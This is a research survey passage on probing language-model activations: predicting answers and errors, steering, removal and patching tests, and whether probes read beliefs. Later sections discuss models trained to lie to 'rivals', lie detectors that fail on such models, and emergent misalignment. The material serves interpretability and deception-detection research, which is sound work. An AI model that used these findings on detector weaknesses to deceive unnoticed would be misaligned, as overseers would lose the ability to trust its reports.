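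On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers often matched the final choice from the start of the trace, long before the reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues conclude that on easy questions the models often keep writing out deliberations after settling on an answer. Since forced answers show much the same thing, this finding doesn't depend on access to activations. The probe's practical advantage is that it takes little compute. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

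The reader is a weaker comparison than it seems, because its instructions let it reply "N/A" whenever the text so far didn't settle the answer. That works for measuring what the trace discloses, but not for measuring how well an outsider could predict the choice. Suppose two models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, the second will name the first model's choice at least 81% of the time just by answering the questions itself, without seeing the trace.

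This probe predicts the model's answer, not whether that answer is correct. If a model is about to choose C and the right option is B, a perfect probe predicts C with full confidence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe for the right option and another for the option the model will choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that such a difference should be expected because a model's decision has to arise somewhere in its activations, whereas correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. In that study, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise.

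## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can outperform the model's own output scores by reading a property that does not affect what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses the property, an experimenter has to change the activation during processing and see whether the output changes. Three common ways to do this are adding the probe's direction to the activation, removing it, and swapping activations between two runs.

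### A feature with zero weight

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, h₁, is 1 if the current step contains an error and −1 if it doesn't. The second, h₂, measures how strongly the evidence so far favours the answer YES. The next layer computes the logit margin as

m = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂.

A probe with weights (1, 0) detects every error. But the next layer gives h₁ zero weight, so setting h₁ to 5 or to 0 leaves the margin unchanged. The network may still compute h₁, for example because an earlier layer produces it as a by-product and nothing in training discourages that.

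More generally, let v hold the next layer's weights, so that m = v·h, and let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Adding αw to the activation changes the margin by

α (v·w).

The probe's accuracy depends on how well w separates the classes, while the effect on the margin depends on the angle between w and v. If h₂ also tends to be higher on steps with errors, a difference-of-means probe might have weights (0.8, 0.6). Adding α times this direction moves the margin by 1.2α, entirely through h₂, so the output changes along the "error direction" even though the network ignores errors.

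*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such a mixture in real activations, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour, while a smaller set affected both the probe and the behaviour.

In a real network, many nonlinear layers follow the probed one, so the experimenter has to run the rest of the model to measure the effect.

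| Test | New activation | What a clear effect supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αw | the output responds to this direction | another direction, layer or strength might work |
| Removal | h − (w·h)w | the output depends on what lies along this direction | the model may use another copy of the information |
| Swapping | h from another run, or only its part along w | the copied state is enough to change the output | the surrounding context may override the copy |

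### Steering and random directions

In the linear example, a random push would usually do little, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to v. In a real network, however, a long enough push in any direction is disruptive. Random pushes corrected some of the wrong answers in the steering test by Sahoo and colleagues. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also found modest gains from random directions on three tasks, including MMLU. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with pushes of the same length in several random directions, at the same layer and token positions.

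*Room to Reconsider* (2026) ran this control in a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answer. In OLMo-2 7B, the learned direction was indistinguishable from a random one. In Qwen3-4B, random directions had no systematic effect, while the learned direction reduced the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero. But it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. An experimenter who counted only abandoned right answers would have missed that the direction made the model keep its answer whether or not it was correct.

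A null result may only mean that the intervention was too weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that adding a correctness direction changed the outputs but did not raise the success rate. The unit-length directions changed each coordinate by only about 0.0003 on average, and most conditions covered six tasks. The model succeeded in 23 of 48 attempts when steered by an adapter trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering. These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about whether the model uses what the probe reads.

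### Twenty-nine ways to steer medical answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used stronger pushes and more data. Liu targeted "overthinking", defined as answering a medical question correctly in at least 60% of sampled traces but incorrectly in a long one. A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures of Llama-3.1-8B with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class. The abstract calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy, but the main text gives balanced accuracy as 62.3%. Another probe distinguished overthinking traces from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy.

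Liu tried 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 test questions. The configurations used differences of means, probe weights and combinations of several directions, at one to five layers. At a typical strength, the steering vector was about 17% as long as the activation.

None of the 29 configurations reliably raised accuracy. Seven lowered it by 3.0 to 12.1 percentage points, each with a p-value below 0.05 or a 95% interval that excludes zero, although the abstract describes all 29 changes as approximately zero. The other 22 changes ranged from −2.6 to +1.8 points. The largest loss came from pushing the model's activations on every question along the average direction from three kinds of failure towards correct traces.

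Weak pushes can't explain this null result, because 38% to 56% of answers changed in the three conditions that Liu examined in full. A small benefit is still possible, since the 95% interval for one representative configuration ran from −2.8 to +2.4 points. The null result also applies only to adding a fixed direction. When Liu trained a small neural network to compute a different push for each activation, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). That gain needs replication, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

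Liu also checked that the code could steer refusal, a behaviour the method is known to change. In the best setting, steering with a direction computed from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts raised refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to 9. Steering towards refusal produced more refusals than steering away from it on seven prompts, and fewer on none (p = 0.008).

The refusal test shows that the code changes the model's behaviour in the intended direction. However, that test used layers 26 to 28 and strengths from 2 to 6, while the medical tests in the main experiment used layers 11 to 19 and strengths from 0.5 to 3. The first token may also determine whether the model refuses, whereas a medical answer depends on a long argument. A stronger check would use the layers and strengths of the medical tests to steer a reasoning behaviour that researchers have already steered this way, such as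 backtracking.

Directions computed from labels may also be the wrong ones to add. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* tested this with a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch to combine six numbers into a target. For example, it can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. The model solved 71% of its test problems, and probes for the final outcome reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace.

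Besides probe weights and differences of means, the researchers tried a vector optimised directly to raise the probability of a correct final answer. In one experiment they steered attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. On 256 problems, the optimised vector corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points (95% interval about −1.4 to +2.9). Steering changed the length of traces and the amount of backtracking, but the effect was not consistently useful. Since even the optimised vector produced no clear gain, a badly chosen direction is a less likely explanation for the weak results, at least for fixed interventions in this small model.

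### Removing information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the removal test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property of words to the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and projected out the directions the classifier used. They then fitted a new classifier to the remaining activations, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. Finally, they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before the removal, its predictions were right about 94% of the time.

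| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

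The probe for the start of a phrase scored well above its baseline of 59%, but removing the information did not hurt the model's performance. The random control matters most for the detailed parts of speech, where deleting 585 random directions is enough to hurt performance badly.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about whether a word starts a phrase lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A property that a model doesn't need for one task may therefore still help a little with another.

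Other researchers have often removed only the probe's own direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this doesn't test whether the model needs the information. After the removal, the old probe's weighted sum is

w·(h − (w·h)w) = w·h − w·h = 0

for every activation, so the old probe fails whatever else the activation contains. The experimenter has to fit a new probe to learn whether the information is gone.

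Jiang gives a two-coordinate example in which the activation stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the next layer uses the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses even though the activation still contains y. If the next layer uses the second copy, the output doesn't change, even though the model depends on y.

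Removing the direction found by logistic regression usually leaves information that another linear probe can read, because that direction differs from the difference between the class means. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the two were about 84 degrees apart, so removing the probe's direction would leave 99.5% of the difference in means. Projecting out the difference in means instead makes the class means equal, and a theorem in *LEACE* shows that no linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction.

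Jiang tested removing directions from the activations of small networks that track a state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Removing only one direction reduced it by at most 4.9% on two of the three tasks, which alone might suggest that the networks don't use the state, but 58 of 60 probes refitted after this removal were within 0.02 of their original accuracy.

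Even repeated removal often left some of the information in place. In one architecture, the network lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy on the bit task, so it evidently depended on the removed directions, but a new probe could still read the state with 86% accuracy. The network had to use the probed state somewhere, because that state was also the answer it had to give. A model solving a mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't have to represent whether it has made an error.

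A null result would be convincing if a new probe failed and the model's performance did not change. Jiang found this in one training run, where a new probe scored 51.4% (chance is 50%) and the network still solved the task. Even in that run, the network might encode the state in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read.

Liu also ran a removal test by projecting out the difference of means for overthinking at layer 16. Liu calls the method LEACE in the abstract but notes in a footnote that the full LEACE projection remains untested. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the full test set (p = 0.010). On 300 questions, it fell by 3.9 points, while ten random removals raised it by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by at most 2.0.

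Removing the real direction therefore did more harm than removing any of the ten random ones, which gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the counting rule for shuffled labels. Removing a random direction may also have taken less out of the activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/64 of an activation's length, and a difference of means can capture much more. Jiang therefore also tests random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

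If the loss is real, the direction is not a separate error signal that the model can do without. As Liu notes, it may overlap with other computations the model needs, or the model may need the direction itself to reason correctly.

### Swapping activations

In a swap, the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another at the same layer and a matching position. Suppose the source run favours the correct answer and the receiving run a wrong one. The usual measure of the effect on the margin is

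recovery = (m after swap − m wrong) / (m correct − m wrong).

A value of 0 means the swap has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the margin of the correct run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that values can fall outside this range, since a swap can overshoot or push the model the other way.

Copying the whole activation transfers everything in it, including the topic and the numbers in the problem. A positive result therefore shows that the activation contains enough to change the output, but not which property did it. A narrower version, which Barez and colleagues describe as a complement to removal, copies only the component along the probe's direction:

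h′ = h + (w·h* − w·h)w,

where h* is the activation from the other run. This tests whether the component that the probe reads is sufficient to produce the effect. If the swap has no effect, the rest of the activation may conflict with the new value, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

Swapping and deletion can give very different results at the same layer. Jiang found that, in a pretrained model on the bit task, a swap at one layer restored 97.5% of the margin, although deleting any single direction there did not impair the model.

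*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that copying in activations from an invalid answer often changed GPT-oss-20B's verdict on a written solution. The effect was strong in early layers, where a swap is much like replacing the text. It was also fairly strong in the layers with the most accurate probes, which is better evidence that the model uses information there to reach its verdict. But activations from an invalid answer carry information about its content as well as its invalidity. Swapping in activations from a different valid answer would show how often new content alone changes the verdict.

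A model that uses such information to judge a solution may not use it to correct its own reasoning. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, swapping activations from correct traces into wrong ones lowered accuracy.

### When steering raises accuracy

Some correctness directions pass a random-direction control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction on 200 questions and steered six models on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, only the learned direction had a significant effect, while a random direction changed the result by −0.8 points and one at right angles to the learned direction by −0.3. In all six models, the learned direction's effect exceeded that of the controls by at least 4 points. However, the study measures the difference in score between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other. The measured effect would therefore be five points if one push lowered the score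 by five points and the opposite push left it unchanged, even though neither push improved it.

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) report that steering produced large improvements over the unsteered model. They asked models to answer mathematics problems directly and recorded each attention head's activation at the end of the prompt. For each head, they computed the difference between the mean activations for correctly and incorrectly answered problems. They then estimated how much moving the activation in this direction would raise the scores of words that tend to begin correct answers. This estimate corresponds to v·w in the linear example. They steered the eight heads with the highest estimates within the last few layers.

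On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes worked much less well. On the harder MATH-500 set, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%.

The controls support an effect specific to the chosen heads and directions. On MATH-500, the full method raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and random directions at the chosen heads gave 39.7%. On the grade-school problems, reversing the direction reduced accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 65.0% without steering. Running the random controls on those problems too would be more informative, because the gain there was about four times as large as on MATH-500.

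The model therefore responds to this direction, but the direction may not represent correctness. Llama's correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and its wrong ones with a dollar sign. Steering made the models write out a short calculation despite the instruction to answer directly, and Llama's average response on the grade-school problems grew from 93 to 143 tokens. With steering, its accuracy was 83.7%, almost the same as the 83.4% it reached when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

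The simplest explanation is that the direction controls whether the model shows its working, which makes the answer more accurate. In that case, format confounds the label and is also how steering improves accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that already asks for working would test this. If the accuracy gain from steering disappeared, the direction would elicit reasoning rather than indicate that the reasoning is correct.

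## When a probe result supports talk of belief

Even if a model uses what a probe reads, it takes a further argument to call the reading a belief. Suppose a probe gives high scores to correct steps and low scores to wrong ones, and a push along the probe's direction changes the output. The model may believe that the correct steps are true. But the same scores could come from how likely the text is, what the task asks for, what a speaker in the context would say, or how well a step fits the text before it. In ordinary reasoning, all four usually agree with truth, so the experimenter needs cases in which they don't:

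| What the probe might track | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Likely text | a common slip, such as (a + b)² = a² + b² |
| What the task asks for | a wrong answer written on request for a multiple-choice test |
| What the speaker would say | a sum by a fictional pupil who always forgets to carry |
| Fit with the preceding text | "Ana bought 92 pens", after the slip 3 × 24 = 62 |

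### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, studies probes trained on examples that cannot separate truth from the answer the task asks for. In each trial of a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

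| Secret bit | Speaker | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we fit a truth probe on ally trials only. On these trials, the truth label always matches the prescribed-answer label, so a probe trained on either one would have the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials can't show which label the probe measures, because the labels agree on those too.

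On rival trials the labels are opposites. Both AUROCs compare the same pairs of trials, but a pair that counts as a success for one label is a failure for the other, and a tie counts as half for both:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it lied on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The truth was still linearly decodable, because a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs. The low score therefore does not show that the model had hidden or erased the truth. Scored against the prescribed answer instead of the true one, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.994.

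The label argument doesn't determine which reading is right for a given probe. In two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Those models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which made about half of those answers false.

Jayabahu is cautious about what the score of 1.000 shows. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than something the model computed. Fitting on both kinds of trial also used about 700 examples instead of 350, including some labelled rival trials. The experiment had no comparison using equal numbers of examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying would also lack labelled lies to train on.

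In a second version of the game, which addresses part of the copying problem, the model has to infer the bit, for example by working out whether one queue holds fewer items than another. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The later layers therefore contain the result of a computation. But no model in the study lied reliably about an inferred bit, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has been shown only for stated bits.

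Refitting a probe for every prompt also makes its scores ambiguous, because a change in score may come from the probe rather than from the model's activations. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was widest under one version where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Both probes were applied to the same activations, so the difference comes entirely from the probes.

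Freezing the probe does not always solve this problem. Jayabahu fitted probes on stated bits and tested them on inferred bits, and one fell to 0.282 on a model for which refitted probes reached 1.000. A study that compares prompts or models should report results for both frozen and refitted probes.

Probes for reasoning errors have the same weakness. Models are ordinarily asked for correct steps, so the labels "correct" and "as requested" are nearly the same. To separate them, an experimenter can ask the model for plausible wrong solutions to some of the problems and label every step by whether it is true. A correctness probe should give low scores to wrong steps whether the model made them by mistake or on request. If it gives high scores to the requested errors, it tracks whether the model did what it was asked, not whether the step is correct.

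### Why an accurate probe may not read a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, generalise the worry. Their argument against inferring belief from a probe's accuracy has three premises:

1. A supervised probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on.
2. An experimenter can label only sentences whose truth is settled.
3. On settled sentences, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists.

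So accuracy on such sentences doesn't show which property the probe has found. Better datasets can rule out some of the alternatives, but ruling out the rest often requires contested sentences, which have no agreed label.

The second and third premises are weaker for mathematics. A program can check a sum that nobody has written down, so we can know whether it is correct even when there is no common belief about it. Validity still tends to coincide with other properties, such as resemblance to the steps in a textbook.

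Levinstein and Herrmann also tested how well such probes generalise by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on scientific facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but it fell to between 37% and 41% on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so the probes responded to it, but incorrectly. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

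A probe's output of 0.9 also need not be the model's degree of belief, even if the probe predicts well. Suppose a forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those predictions, since he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, training penalises a probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe learns to turn whatever the activations contain into good predictions, whether or not the model believes them.

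If a model writes 3 × 24 = 62 because it takes 62 to be right, a probe that measured its belief would score the step as correct. Training on correctness labels penalises that score because the step is wrong. So the better a probe detects sincere mistakes, the less its output can match what the model believed when it made them. The output could still match a doubt that arose afterwards, so a study should report whether the activations come from before or after the error.

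### Looking for truth without labels

The method of Burns and colleagues avoids the problem of labelling by looking for consistency instead. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for a statement and its negation, the probe minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The second term, which discourages a score of 0.5 for every statement, also pushes every score to an extreme. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001, however unsure the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the scores can at best indicate which statements the model accepts, not how strongly.

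Truth satisfies the formula, but so does any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a river. If a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention a river, and the reverse for all others, its loss is zero on every pair, even though its scores don't depend on the answer.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) identifies classes of features that meet the consistency condition without being knowledge, and shows that this method and other unsupervised ones detect such features in practice. In one experiment, the methods sometimes learn to predict the implicit opinion of a character in the text. Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure with plain statements and their negations. At the last layer of LLaMA-30B, the probe's average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. It had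 learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

If the method finds whatever feature is most prominent, it will find truth in some datasets and an opinion or a negation in others. Burns and colleagues defend the method by observing that it often works with very few unlabelled pairs, which suggests that truth is prominent and easy to find. That may well be so in their data, but an experimenter who applied the method to reasoning traces would still need labelled examples to learn which feature it had found.

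### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model uses it as a belief. All four criteria come in degrees, and none is sufficient alone. They concern single statements, so they need some adaptation for reasoning.

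Accuracy matters because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and false beliefs rarely do. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should know the answer. For reasoning errors, an experimenter could first collect steps that the model judges correctly in isolation, such as 3 × 24 = 72, and then test whether the probe scores them correctly inside long traces. Steps beyond the model's ability are a poor test, because even a model with good belief representations would have false beliefs about them.

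Coherence means that the representation obeys the rules of logic and probability, and that it doesn't change when a sentence is reworded. Otherwise there would be no single answer to what the model believes. A probe should therefore give 3 × 24 = 72 and 24 × 3 = 72 nearly the same score. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that step 1 is valid and 0.6 that step 2 is valid, it must also give a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 that both are. These checks aren't possible in studies that score each trace only once.

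Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A model might track truth differently for each topic, but then an experimenter could not read its beliefs about a new topic. A study of reasoning errors would have to fit a probe on, say, arithmetic and apply it unchanged to geometry and logic. The detectors of Sun and colleagues carried over from isolated sums to sums within word problems, but this is only a mild test of uniformity because both settings used only addition.

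Use is the hardest criterion to test because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the goal. A speaker can use the same true belief to inform or to mislead. Jayabahu's game, in which the model should tell an ally the value of a bit and tell a rival the opposite, suggests a test. Suppose the bit is 1 and we change the model's representation of it to 0. If the model uses that representation as a belief, its answer to the ally should change from 1 to 0, and its answer to the rival from 0 to 1. If the representation instead encodes the prescribed answer, changing it to 0 would make the model answer 0 to both.

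Jayabahu's own interventions added the same direction on every trial, so they can't separate these two cases. But they are another example of the more accurate direction having the weaker effect. In a model instructed to deceive, the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1 ranged only from 37% to 52% under pushes along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial. It ranged from 16% to 93% under pushes along the direction fitted on ally trials, which was far worse at reading the truth.

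In a reasoning task, the model's goal could be to solve the problem or to write a convincing wrong solution. Correcting the model's belief about a step should help with both. A direction that only makes the model write more carefully would improve its solutions, but it wouldn't help the model place a deliberate error where the error changes the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. For reasoning traces, this question needs an answer, because a model that believes step 2 is wrong should still believe it at step 3 unless something has changed that belief.

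They look inside the model partly because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make that less convincing for current systems. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, among them whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed

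logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)),

with a and b fitted separately for each prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, while weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found similarly that larger models pass consistency checks on their answers more often.

Such experiments offer a standard for probes that doesn't depend on correctness labels, though they don't show what the activations represent. An experimenter could ask about one step of a trace in many ways, infer z from the answers, and test whether the probe predicts z. The informative steps are wrong ones with high z, because a belief probe should score them as correct and an error detector should not.

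### The case for a shared representation of truth

The failures on negated sentences may be partly due to narrow training data. Bürger and colleagues (2024) showed that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes general truth with a component that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. This supports the existence of a general truth direction, although a probe trained on too narrow a set of examples can miss it.

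Transfer between datasets also supports talk of belief, because a probe that had learned the quirks of one dataset would not transfer well to others. On unfamiliar tasks, Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy with a difference-of-means probe on LLaMA2-7B-chat, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer was correct and 60.9% for using the probability of the answer. For Mistral-7B, the probe reached 77.1%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

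However, the shared property need not be truth. Three of the eight test datasets ask for the best continuation of a text. In one of them, Story Cloze, the right answer is the ending that suits a short story, and the probe was right 73% of the time. A fictional ending isn't true or false, so the probe must be sensitive to how well a text fits together. Likelihood alone is a less promising explanation, because the model's own probabilities gave only 57% on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues also left interventions to future work, so their result doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

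The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues adds a reason to expect a truth representation. Each training text pairs two subjects with attributes, such as a capital with a country. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When the number of attributes is large, recognising which kind of text it is lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

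The saving is a full bit when half of the texts are false, and still 0.08 bits when only 1% are.

The network first memorises the correct attributes, then learns to compare the attribute in the text with the stored one. If they match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter activation. The next operation rescales every activation to the same length. This enlarges the remaining parts of a shorter activation, so the model predicts the next attribute with more confidence. The rescaling also makes true and false texts linearly separable. In one set of runs, memorisation took about 1,000 batches of training text, and the truth encoding appeared only after about 7,500.

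The assumption that falsehoods cluster has some support in real text. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. As the theory predicts, Llama-3-8B gave the correct attribute about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the class means to its activations tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

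This account explains why a truth direction might exist and affect the output, but it doesn't establish belief. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that is frequent in the training data, so the account can't distinguish truth from what people commonly write. After using the direction to detect one falsehood, the model also becomes more likely to produce another, whereas a person who notices a mistake would normally try to correct it. But a person imitating an unreliable author would behave as the model does, so the finding doesn't rule out belief. In a reasoning trace, the same mechanism could make a correct next step less likely after an error, but Ravfogel and colleagues tested only simple facts.

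### What happens when a model plays a role

Role-play separates what is true from what a speaker in the context would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models adopt fifteen historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the persona would have accepted, such as "light waves travel through an aether", with false statements on similar topics the persona would have rejected. They scored both with truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, using a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

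They also presented the persona's false beliefs as the model's own statements, then told it that many experts disagree and asked if it was sure. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B after two kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning uses 300 questions and answers in character. Character training goes further, with a written description of the character's worldview and passages in which the character reflects on itself.

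| Training | Rise in probe score for the persona's false beliefs | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character, but the probe scores hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues report that prompting also changed what the model said but had little effect on the representation. These results are evidence against the idea that the probe only tracks what the speaker would say.

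The persona did affect the probe scores, however. Under prompting and fine-tuning, for all fifteen personas, scores fell less for false statements the persona would have accepted than for false statements it would have rejected. A probe that measured only truth should not have distinguished the two kinds, since both are false.

The persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model adopted any persona. That is well above the score of the average falsehood. The model may be unsure about some of these statements, or the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have asserted it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for probe scores and behaviour together.

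Those two measures can give conflicting results. The study also examined emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Such training raised the probe scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, more than twice the rise from character training, but the model defended its false claims in 56% of cases, slightly less often than after character training. The comparison is loose, because the statements differ and the 56% appears to cover all thirteen categories of statement, not just atrocities. Still, the ranking of the two kinds of training could depend on which measure an experimenter uses.

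*Did you lie?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that testing a lie detector requires independent evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and that most existing test models do not provide it. The post describes thirteen models trained to lie whose written reasoning does provide this evidence. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been prompted to lie.

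### Doubting a step and being likely to fail

Reasoning probes, unlike probes of factual statements, raise the question of whether the signal they detect has the content of a belief, such as that step 2 is wrong. The signal may only predict that the attempt will fail. Similarly, an examiner might predict a bad mark from a candidate's increasingly shaky handwriting, although the handwriting doesn't express the candidate's opinion of the answer.

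Uncertainty about the answer is one source of such a signal. Suppose a model samples each answer from its own probabilities, which give the right answer 90% on half of the problems and 50% on the rest. A probe that detects only this difference in certainty would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.74. The model may have degrees of belief about the answer, but the probe would get this result even if the model had no beliefs about its own reasoning. The same could happen across attempts at a single problem if some attempts leave the model less certain than others.

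A detector can also find a conflict that the model doesn't represent. For example, several of the detectors built by Sun and colleagues compare the model's digit with the true digit. The activations can contain both digits without containing the judgement that they disagree, because the detector makes the comparison. Saying that the model knows its sum is wrong would credit it with a step that the experimenter's software carried out.

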